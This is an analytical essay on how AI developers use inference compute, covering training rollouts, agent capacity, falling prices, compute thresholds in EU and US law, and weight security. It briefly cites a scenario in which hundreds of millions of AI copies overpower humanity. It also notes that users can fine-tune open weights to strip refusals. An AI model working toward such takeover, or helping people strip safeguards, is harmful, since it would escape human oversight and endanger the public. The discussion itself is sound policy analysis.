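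*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, so the agents would take 0.13% of it. But a model might have ten times as many active parameters, and agents also read long files and their own earlier work. If the larger model and the reading each multiply the cost by ten, the bill is $5.3 billion a year, or 13% of the total. The bill would be lower if the agents spent most of their time waiting for programs to finish. A company can also have more than one platform. We therefore can't tell from a count of agents whether internal use is trivial or a large part of the research budget.

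This work resembles both of Ord's scenarios. When a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run became unstable, the laboratory pays for each new request, as a customer would. But the benefit comes through the next model, which every customer can use, and the laboratory pays before it knows whether that model will succeed, as with training.

Some agents start training runs themselves. The text an agent writes to plan and launch a reinforcement learning run is internal use, while the rollouts in that run are inference during training. Tom's Hardware puts both in Anthropic's research line, along with pre-training. Treating the whole line as evidence for the training scenario would therefore count an engineer's ordinary coding help as inference during training.

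Internal use may matter more for progress than its cost suggests. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in the amended filing's risk factors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for deciding which safety measures its models need. The newsletter thezvi describes the filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", meaning that AI does the work of improving AI. Companies have a legal reason to list every serious possibility among their risk factors, so the warning doesn't prove that progress has already accelerated that much.

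### How much could go to rollouts and synthetic data?

The accounts set limits on inference during training, but only with assumptions about what a research budget contains. For every dollar of pre-training, let ρ be the spending on reinforcement learning and σ the spending on generating synthetic data. Let g be the share of reinforcement learning spending that goes to generating attempts, with the rest going to learning from them. The share of this combined training budget that goes to inference is then

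q = (gρ + σ) / (1 + ρ + σ)

Not all research compute has this mix. If a share m has it, and the rest contains no inference during training, rollouts and synthetic data take m × q of research compute. The table shows this calculation for Anthropic's $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning per dollar of pre-training (ρ) | $0.02 | $0.30 | $1.00 |
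| Share of that spent on generating attempts (g) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Synthetic data per dollar of pre-training (σ) | $0 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Share of the training budget that is inference (q) | 1% | 22% | 63% |
| Share of research compute with this mix (m) | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Rollouts and synthetic data, share of research compute | 0.1% | 11% | 63% |
| Rollouts and synthetic data, amount | $6 million | $660 million | $3.8 billion |
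| Rollouts and synthetic data, share of all compute | 0.06% | 7% | 42% |

The low case combines the lowest plausible estimate for R1's reinforcement learning with OpenAI's 2024 share for final runs, and assumes that no training inference happens outside those runs. This is almost certainly too low for Anthropic in 2026, since a lab that sells reasoning models must run many reinforcement learning experiments. The high case assumes equal spending on pre-training and reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested, adds as much again for synthetic data, and applies the same mix to every experiment. It is probably too high because it makes no allowance for internal use, but a developer that generated several dollars' worth of synthetic data per dollar of pre-training could exceed it.

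The middle case is an illustration, not a best guess, because no public information determines its values. Most of the uncertainty comes from m and σ. Researchers have measured g in several systems, and companies have occasionally hinted at ρ, but almost all information about the composition of experiments and the amount of discarded synthetic text is private.

Inference during training would have taken more of Anthropic's compute than serving paying customers only if rollouts and synthetic data made up more than about 40% of research compute ($2.38 billion out of $5.93 billion). The following estimates assume that rollouts take 70% of reinforcement learning compute (g = 70%) and that the mix of training is the same throughout the research budget. Without synthetic data, Anthropic would have to spend about 1.3 times as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, or 2.5 times as much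 if a fifth of the research budget went to internal use. With 50 cents of synthetic data per dollar of pre-training and no internal use, 34 cents of reinforcement learning would be enough.

The threshold was higher for OpenAI in 2025. It paid Microsoft $6.05 billion for serving, and rollouts and synthetic data would have had to take 57% of its research payments to match that. If OpenAI generated no synthetic data and g was 70%, reinforcement learning would have had to cost more than four times as much as pre-training to reach that share. Serving therefore probably took more of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than inference during training did, unless OpenAI generated synthetic data on a very large scale. For Anthropic in 2026, either could have been larger.

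Company accounts can't show how much training compute goes to inference, because they sort costs by purpose. A rollout and the weight update that follows it serve the same purpose, so both belong under research and development. A company could separate them only by recording what each chip was doing, and even then it would need rules for unclear cases, such as a test that engineers run on a half-trained model. It also has little reason to publish the result, since competitors could learn a good deal about its methods from the ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training. Even DeepSeek, which published chip-hours for R1, didn't separate the hours spent generating attempts from the hours spent learning from them.

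To replace the bounds with a measurement, a developer would have to publish the chip-hours it used for rollouts, synthetic data and internal use, along with its total chip-hours for research. The figures would need to include abandoned runs and text it generated and discarded.

### Google, Meta and other developers

No comparable split exists for Google or Meta. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the total compute available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. It measures compute in Nvidia H100 equivalents. For example, a Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s because it can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The estimates combine research, training and serving, and Epoch AI considers them especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta.

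Google's spending on chips would be a misleading substitute, because its AI laboratory has no access to the large portion of computing power that Google rents to other companies or uses for other products. The same problem now applies to SpaceXAI, which has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of capacity. A chip that SpaceXAI owns may be serving Claude's customers or generating Anthropic's training data.

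The disclosures by MiniMax and Z.ai are useful evidence about Chinese developers, but the two companies' combined spending on research compute was about 7% of OpenAI's in 2024. The share spent on final training runs also doesn't show how much of either company's budget went to rollouts. Both companies can learn from published work and the output of stronger models, so they should need less experimentation. Epoch AI therefore expected final runs to take up a larger share of their research compute, and found this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. With only three companies and wide margins of error, it drew no firm conclusion.

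Even the more detailed figures go out of date quickly. By You's estimate, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At Anthropic's rate, spending doubles every six months, so a change in how it uses new chips could overturn the early 2026 split within a year.

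## What does each scenario mean for the pace of AI and for who can use it?

If new abilities come mainly from inference at deployment, the first systems that can do a given job will be expensive and few, and people who can pay more will get better results. If they come mainly from inference during training, every customer will get each new model's abilities at roughly the usual price, and progress might speed up. Recent price data show the cost of a given level of performance falling by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year, so heavy use of inference at deployment would probably delay the spread of a new ability by a few years at most.

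### Two capability profiles

| | Inference at deployment | Inference during training |
|---|---|---|
| What raises ability | Spending more on each task | Training the next model |
| Tasks that gain most | Long tasks and tasks with checkable answers | Tasks the developer trained on, mostly checkable ones |
| Cost per use | Rises with ability | Stays about the same |
| How an ability spreads | Gradually, as prices fall | All at once, when the developer releases the model |
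| Who gets it first | Whoever can pay for the most inference | The developer, then every customer |

Ord expects extra inference at deployment to help most with tasks that people do by methodical reasoning or that take people a long time. Customers can also choose where to use it, for example by spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question. They can't do this with extra pre-training, because a bigger model makes every answer more expensive, even for easy questions.

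The two scenarios differ more in who pays than in which tasks improve. Reinforcement learning also depends on checkable answers, so either scenario would produce systems that are much better at mathematics and programming than at persuasion or judgement. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a developer can't, for example, send a regulator 10,000 emails to find out which ones are convincing.

The "cost per use" row describes the ideal case. Training keeps the cost down only if the new model can answer without the long chain of thought that produced its training data, and R1 still needed it. Today's reasoning models therefore fall between the two profiles.

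### How many tasks the same chips can handle

After training a large model, a developer can use the same chips to run it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei's prediction that these chips could run "millions of instances" of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord considers the number of instances important because it determines how much a new model can change on the day it is ready.

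If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks per day. A cluster that could work on a million tasks at once would manage 10,000 at the same speed, or all million at one hundredth of the speed. The second option would cut Amodei's figure of 10–100 times human speed to 0.1–1 times human speed.

Ord's comparison with an equally powerful model that got its ability from pre-training overstates the gap. More pre-training compute usually means a bigger model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with 100 times the pre-training compute has 10 times the parameters and needs 10 times the compute per token. Suppose 100 times more inference helps as much as 100 times more pre-training, which is the favourable end of the range Ord cites. The smaller model then needs 10 times as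 much compute per task as the bigger one, so the same chips can handle 10% as many tasks. That share falls back towards 1% if the developer would have spent the extra pre-training compute on more text instead of a bigger model.

Even 1% could be a lot of work. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents, each a continuously running session of a model, could run on the AI chips that manufacturers can build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. High-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they converted projected memory shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents for the most capable models. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, the same hours as 4.2 full-time employees.

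| Model | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours | The same, if each task takes 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, low estimate | 33 million | 140 million | 1.4 million |
| Frontier models, high estimate | 171 million | 700 million | 7 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 80 million |

The last column is an extrapolation from their figures. Extra inference leaves the number of sessions unchanged, since a chip generates as many tokens as before, but each task takes up 100 sessions, or one session for 100 times as long. For frontier models, that reduces the available labour from more than that of all the knowledge workers in the United States, roughly 100 million people, to between 1% and 7% of that workforce. These comparisons count only hours, but agents often work faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

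No single company will have all these chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute is probably used outside those labs. A lab with a tenth of the total (a hypothetical share) could run 3.3 million frontier agents at the low estimate, or 33,000 tasks at a time if each used 100 times as much inference. Delays in building data centres could reduce these numbers further.

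New chips would make up for a hundredfold increase within a few years. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while total 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At that 4.6-fold annual rate, capacity would grow about a hundredfold in three years.

That pace probably won't last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the study, attributes much of the growth to a change of chip generation. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, would have only 2.2 times that of the GB300. These figures estimate what the hardware could do in principle, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 reached about half of the predicted output.

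### What the first human-level systems would cost

Ord told 80,000 Hours that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute, and supposed that an AI system able to transform society would need two more such steps, or 10,000 times more. In his example, if all of that increase has to come from inference, a system that would have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000 an hour. Companies would try to hand over all kinds of jobs immediately at $1 an hour, but the system might change very little at first if it cost $10,000.

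By the Chinchilla rule, two more steps of pre-training would make the model 100 times bigger and each token 100 times as expensive. If the bigger model costs $1 an hour, the smaller one costs 1 cent, and using 10,000 times more inference raises that to $100 an hour. This is more than most workers earn but well within what companies pay some specialists. Ord's argument still works at that price, but it applies to fewer jobs.

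The high starting price would also slow growth. A company could earn large profits at once from cheap human-level systems and use them to buy chips for more copies, but not if the systems cost more than the people they replace.

Society would get some warning as well. Researchers could study an expensive system for years before most businesses could afford it, and governments could see what was coming. Ord suggests that at a million dollars an hour, a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly would be worth the $6 million. A forum post from January 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, applies the same reasoning to a scenario in which the creator of the first human-level AI runs several hundred million copies on the chips that trained it, and together they overpower humanity. The post treats this scenario as less worrying if each copy costs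 1,000 times more than expected, because only several hundred thousand could then run.

High prices protect less well against a small number of copies doing very valuable work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same 6% would support the equivalent of 10,000 copies at that speed, or 500,000 at human speed. If the company used them all for AI research, it would have far more researchers than any laboratory employs today. The forecast is speculative, but it illustrates how a hundredfold increase in cost can rule out mass deployment while still allowing rapid research inside a company.

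Today's best agents seem to cost more than $1 an hour and far less than $10,000. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute in their estimate served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this by the hours that a fifth of 33–171 million agents would work gives $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which end of one range is matched with which end of the other. That is similar to what people earn in rich countries, though an agent may do much more in an hour on the tasks it can handle.

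Whether agents are becoming more expensive compared with people is disputed. In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt argued that bills can rise simply because models take on bigger tasks. Ord replied that in METR's data, the cost per hour of human work replaced has sometimes risen even at the task length where a model gives the best value. Greenblatt answered that the data show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early, and that an agent that knew it had a small budget would probably have worked differently and done better. Ord accepted the point, so the data don't settle the question.

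### How fast an expensive ability becomes cheap

Ord expects the price of an expensive system to fall in steps, perhaps halving every few months, and new groups of customers to start using it at each step. How long each group waits therefore depends on how fast prices fall.

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes such savings to better chips, more efficient software, shorter reasoning, and smaller models trained on the output of larger ones.

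Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI followed this up in the autumn with *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens it used. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they found that costs fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest when a model first reached a score, at about 66% a quarter, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later.

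Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the same report. On GPQA Diamond, o3 answered about 81% of the questions correctly at 30 cents each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. Pplware dates o3's release to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so the starting price may be for that model. The price also fell much faster than average, as the average rate would make it about 45 times lower after 18 months.

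The table shows how long prices would take to fall by various factors if each rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | Fall per year | 100-fold | 200-fold | 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 5× | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| Epoch AI, high end | 10× | 2.0 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| Emberson and Roodman, average | 13× | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Emberson and Roodman, two years after a score is first reached | 4.7× | 3.0 years | 3.4 years | 6.0 years |

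A system that starts at $10,000 an hour has to become 200 times cheaper to compete with a worker who costs $50 an hour. At these rates, that takes between two and three and a half years, which would be the warning time in Ord's example. If the system starts at $100 an hour, the warning time is less than six months at any of these rates.

These rates may not apply to real work. Developers can train models specifically for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on a larger model's output do disproportionately well on these benchmarks but tend to be brittle on other tasks. A model may also need to be a certain size to act as a capable general agent. Emberson and Roodman have only three years of data, and they assume customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which most customers don't do, so most save less.

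Prices will also stop falling at some point. Ord warns that this could happen while a system is still too expensive for almost all tasks. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that human brains use far less energy than AI systems, so there should be a lot of room for improvement. Ord agreed, but thought that such improvement might take a breakthrough rather than continued refinement.

Some of the fall in prices could reverse if companies have been selling below cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that fierce competition had pushed AI companies to set low prices and that their margins were still negative overall. Anthropic, however, doesn't seem to be selling below cost. According to its accounts, serving customers cost it only 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could cut prices a good deal further before losing money on each answer.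 Emberson and Roodman suggest, but didn't test, that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in prices comes from lower profits, and the cost of running the models falls more slowly than the price.

### Who gets the best results

Anyone could once use the best AI system in the world for $20 a month. Ord illustrates this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. He thinks that era ended when OpenAI introduced a subscription that offered more inference at ten times the price. The scenario *AI 2027* likewise forecast that the best agents of 2025 would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

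Prices per token haven't moved the same way. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in 2026. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, less than for Opus 5, and says Opus 5.5 matches the company's Fable 5.1 on much of its work. Xataka also notes that users feel they get less use out of their subscriptions with each new model. This can happen even as prices per token fall, because newer models use more tokens on harder tasks.

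Differences in access therefore now depend mostly on how many tokens a customer can buy. At Opus 5.5's price, a 10,000-token answer costs 20 cents and a million-token task costs $20. Running that task 100 times and keeping the best result costs $2,000. A company might pay this to fix a serious fault in its software, but few individuals would.

As prices fall, people with smaller budgets get the same abilities later. If an ability gets 5 to 13 times cheaper each year, someone who can spend ten times as much per task gets it 11 to 17 months before everyone else. A budget 100 times larger gives a lead of two to three years. New abilities get cheaper faster, so for them a tenfold budget gives a lead of only about six months. These are upper limits, because extra inference eventually stops improving the result and customers can't buy an ability that no model has.

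Even a short lead can matter if everyone is competing for the same thing, such as a patent or a profitable trade. Employees of the AI companies are best placed to get such a lead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in six months. OpenAI only has to assign chips to support such an increase, while most outside customers would have to pay for it.

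Whether companies keep offering more expensive tiers depends on how many people buy them. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month, bringing in $20 million. If a fifth of them move up to each new tier at ten times the price, 200,000 people paying $200 bring in $40 million and 40,000 paying $2,000 bring in $80 million. If only a twentieth move up each time, the two tiers bring in $10 million and $5 million. Ord thinks the share who move up could decide whether scaling inference at deployment pays for further progress.

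In the training scenario, everyone who can afford the ordinary price gets the full ability, but low running costs don't guarantee that this price will be low. A developer with large upfront costs and small costs per customer resembles a software company, and Ord points out that such industries tend to have few sellers. If one company had a clear lead, it could charge far more than its costs. In the deployment scenario, where most of the cost lies in serving each customer, smaller companies can compete more easily, and Wiblin expects more of the profit to go to chip makers. Customers might therefore face high prices in either scenario, because of serving costs in the deployment scenario and developers' profit margins in the training scenario.

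### Could training on amplified output bring general AI sooner?

The training scenario would have a bigger effect on timelines if repeated amplification and distillation worked for language models. Ord argues that each cycle may take much less time than a new pre-training run, so many small improvements could add up before the next large model is ready. The final model would also be cheap to run, so no period of high prices would slow its spread.

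Short cycles are plausible. AlphaGo Zero's longer run went through at most 1,160 cycles in 40 days, or about one every 50 minutes. R1's post-training took 2–6% as many GPU-hours as pre-training its base model, so DeepSeek could have repeated it roughly 20 to 40 times on the same chips in the time pre-training took.

However, cycles get longer as tasks get longer. A model that writes 50 tokens per second takes five and a half hours to write a million-token attempt, and more chips can't shorten a single chain of thought by much. If the task includes running experiments or waiting for people to respond, a cycle could take days or weeks. Ord lists slow cycles as one way the process could fail, along with needing ever larger models or years of engineering.

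Fast cycles also don't help if the improvements soon run out. Suppose the first cycle improves a model by an amount g, and each later cycle adds a fraction r of what the previous one added. The total improvement can never exceed

g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the limit is 2g, and three cycles reach seven eighths of it, so a developer gets one modest jump and then has to wait for a new base model or method. With r = 0.9, the limit is 10g, and seven cycles reach about half of it, so a developer could make several generations' worth of progress in a few months. No published series of cycles for a large language model is long enough to estimate r.

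Reaching general AI also requires that improvement on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Ord doubts that it will, because reinforcement learning has a poor record of such transfer. DeepMind's early Atari system could learn to play about 50 games, but it had to train a separate agent for each. Branwen is more optimistic about the method, but he concedes in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that o1-style training may only raise benchmark scores once, unless it starts to transfer to very different tasks. Even without general intelligence, systems that are superhuman at mathematics and programming could speed up AI research, much of which is programming.

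Ord gives the literal procedure about a 10% chance of working. He thinks there is a substantial chance that something similar could lead to explosive improvement, but doesn't quantify it. His case for shorter timelines is therefore mostly that this possibility deserves attention, and he doesn't predict that it will happen.

Branwen's case for training on a model's output instead of selling it also undermines the idea that the public would get warning in the deployment scenario. The more a model costs to serve, the more reason its developer has to keep it private until a successor can do the same work cheaply. The public would then not see the expensive early stage that Ord hopes to learn from. A developer has less reason to keep a model private if it needs the revenue or if a competitor is about to release something similar.

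Forecasts for strong general AI moved only slightly with the arrival of inference scaling. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus moved about a year closer, to mid-2031, when OpenAI announced o3, but it had been fluctuating between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. A similar market on Manifold moved from 2030 to 2029. The post suggests that forecasters may already have expected something like o3. The shift may also have been small because o3 showed that more inference could produce abilities earlier than expected, but at a price of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

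## What does each scenario mean for regulation?

Several laws single out powerful AI models by the compute used to train them. The laws count most of the inference a developer uses in training and none of the inference customers use at deployment. If new abilities come mainly from inference at deployment, these laws will miss some capable systems. If the abilities come mainly from inference during training, more models will cross the legal threshold, but a developer may be able to use its strongest model internally for a long time before the public learns anything about it.

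### What each law counts

A training-compute threshold is a number of operations above which a developer takes on extra duties. Its main attraction is that the developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer can contest the presumption but has to supply the evidence.

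The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning rollouts by name, but they fit the rule because they are private data that the model generates and then learns from.

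Developers can leave out compute spent on testing, on experiments that only informed their staff, and on generating synthetic data that is publicly available. They can also leave out compute spent training reward models and any "parent" model used for distillation. If o1 did write training data for o3, OpenAI would have to count the compute o1 used to write it, but not the compute used to train o1. The guidelines set out how the Commission will apply the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

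The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

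| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts, named in the law |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded text | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Answering customers | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

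The silence on synthetic data could affect whether a model crosses the threshold. In the earlier example of a developer who makes a tenth of the pre-training text synthetic and lets the model reason privately before writing, generating that text takes about 3.7 times as much compute as pre-training. If pre-training takes 4×10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.9×10^26 FLOP. The model is over California's threshold if generating the text counts as part of "the original training run", and well under it otherwise.

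### A model that crosses the line because of inference

The model in the first section's example has 10^11 active parameters and 640 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. Suppose its developer pre-trained it on 10^13 tokens.

| Activity | FLOP | Total that counts in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0×10^24 | 6.0×10^24 |
| Learning from the rollouts | 3.8×10^24 | 9.8×10^24 |
| Generating the rollouts | 1.3×10^24 | 1.11×10^25 |
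| Answering a trillion customer requests | 2×10^27 | 1.11×10^25 |

Without the inference used to generate rollouts, the model would stay just below the EU's threshold. Answering a trillion requests takes 200 times as much compute as that threshold, but none of it counts toward the training total. The developer would need about 18 times as much reinforcement learning to reach California's threshold. Reinforcement learning may have pushed xAI's Grok 4 over that threshold. Ord estimates that its post-training took about 10^26 FLOP, and if pre-training took as much, reinforcement learning doubled a total that would otherwise have been right at California's threshold.

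Cases this close depend on how the developer measures compute. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so in the example an honest estimate of 8.6×10^24 FLOP would be acceptable and fall below the threshold. Developers may also calculate compute by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and average utilisation. Chips do far less arithmetic per hour when generating text than in the learning phase. If generation takes 70% of the time, a developer that applies the learning phase's utilisation to the whole run will overstate its reinforcement learning compute by a factor of about 2.5.

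If a developer trains its next model on answers the current one gave to customers, the rule on private synthetic data seems to cover the compute that produced those answers. It's less clear whether the developer must also count the compute for answers it didn't select, since it would have generated them for customers anyway.

### Do thresholds still pick out the most capable models?

Between February and October 2025, Ord softened his warning about thresholds, writing in the later version that regulators didn't necessarily have to abandon them. Both versions use the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when given 10,000 times more inference.

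The example is optimistic about inference even by Ord's own rule of thumb. In the February paper, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, so four such increases would lift the model to the equivalent of about 6×10^26 FLOP. At the bottom of the range he cites, where each is worth only half, the model would just reach California's threshold of 10^26. Ruiloba Portilla's data on reasoning models give a result close to Ord's, but they cover a single tenfold step in training compute on one benchmark. Nobody has shown that the exchange rate holds for four tenfold steps in inference.

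Ord concedes that performance often stops rising long before that. As evidence that developers are raising the limit, he points out that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini in ARC Prize's tests. But these are different models, and the increase for the o3 preview alone was only 172-fold.

*The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, offers DeepSeek-R1 as a real case. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and it matched the scores OpenAI had reported for o1. This shows that a strong model can fall below the threshold, but not that inference was the reason, because R1 also benefited from efficient pre-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so o1 may not be above the threshold either.

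Thresholds can also still identify the most capable models after they stop indicating how capable those models are. Ord noted in October that the developers with the most training compute can use long chains of thought too, so their models will usually still be the best. The ranking fails when someone gives a smaller model an unusual amount of inference compute. Ord expects this to happen first on a few important tasks, with perhaps 100,000 times the normal compute. At the chip price used in earlier examples ($2 an hour), an ordinary 10,000-token answer from the example model costs 1.1 cents, so 100,000 times as much compute costs about $1,100, which a company or government could easily afford for an answer it really wanted.

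*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the objections to thresholds and similarly concludes that they remain useful as a first filter but are not enough on their own. It also says that no existing regime addresses inference. That is true of inference at deployment, but the EU's rule on synthetic data explicitly covers inference during training.

### Stolen and openly released weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it. In February, Ord argued that if training compute stops growing while inference at deployment grows a hundredfold, stolen weights are worth only what it would cost to train such a model, and that this cost falls by a factor of about four each year. In October he changed the claim from "reducing" the value of securing weights to "somewhat reducing" it, and added an exception for thieves who need only a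 few excellent results, such as information for making a chemical or biological weapon.

The exception matters much more than its place in the text suggests. At the same chip prices, training the example model costs about $62 million. A thief who wants to run a business that gives a billion answers, each with 100 times the normal inference, must still spend $1.1 billion on chips, so stealing the model saves only 5% of the combined cost of training and inference. But a thief who wants 1,000 answers, each with 10,000 times the normal inference, spends only $111,000 on chips and saves 99.8% of the combined cost.

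Even the first thief may save more than this. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so anyone starting from scratch might also have to pay for many failed experiments. If developing the weights would have cost ten times as much as the final run, the commercial thief saves over a third.

The training scenario makes stealing model weights more attractive, because the thief gets a model with the distilled abilities that costs little to run. Current US state law does little about the theft itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but stealing weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York defines the term the same way.

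Ord treats openly released weights similarly. In February he thought high running costs could make them "much less valuable" to users and less dangerous. In October he expected a smaller effect and repeated the exception for misuse. High costs also protect the public from misuse of open weights only for a while. If prices keep falling at their recent rate, a harmful task that costs $10,000 when a developer releases the weights might cost $100 two or three years later. By then nobody can withdraw the weights, and users can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in refusals.

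The EU's rules widen this gap. They exempt developers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-weight model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore face the fewest obligations, even though its users can run as much inference as they like. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities.

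### Oversight through data centres

Large training runs need many chips in one place, which makes them visible to governments. Ord expects governments to lose some of this visibility if developers scale inference at deployment, because developers can answer requests from many smaller sites. In February, Ord pointed out that a government offering faster approval of power plants would have less bargaining power if companies no longer needed so much electricity in one place.

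In October, Ord extended this claim to chip export controls and to know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud companies to check who rents their chips. More companies can supply chips for inference than for frontier training, so he expects these measures to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

He is probably too pessimistic about overseeing large-scale use. A trillion ordinary answers would keep more than 600,000 chips busy for a year, and nobody can hide that many. Export controls might become more effective at limiting what a country can do with AI, since each task would use more of a limited supply of chips. But a thief who wants 1,000 answers with heavy inference needs only about 76 chips for a month. Data-centre oversight therefore fails for small numbers of compute-heavy runs, which also weaken the case for caring less about weights.

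Developers can also spread the inference they do in training across many sites, as INTELLECT-2's developers did. A government watching large data centres would then see only the central cluster that updates the model, and could badly underestimate the size of the training run.

Ansari describes another problem with moving know-your-customer rules from training to inference. A company that wants to train a large model signs a big contract, so the cloud provider knows who it is. Inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them from other software, and checking them raises privacy questions that checking a training contract doesn't.

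### Models that stay inside the laboratory

If developers use inference mainly for training, their total compute counts towards the thresholds, but the strongest model may exist long before anyone outside can use it. Ord warns that a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing, because the EU's threshold "only requires oversight when the model is placed on the EU market". Until the release, the public could not try the model or get used to the idea of stricter policies, and the release would be a bigger shock.

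For models intended for the EU market, the European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to exceed the compute threshold. It treats the start of that run as the beginning of the model's life, and developers must assess and reduce risks from then on. But the notification only has to give the compute and the method of estimating it, so the Commission may learn that a large model is coming without learning what it can do.

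Ord's point is stronger for a model that the developer never intends to sell. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Legal opinion differs on how far the Act exempts internal use. Ansari cites Pistillo, who finds that the Act covers internally used AI *systems* with only narrow exceptions, but Ansari adds that nobody has worked out what the duties mean for inference inside a company.

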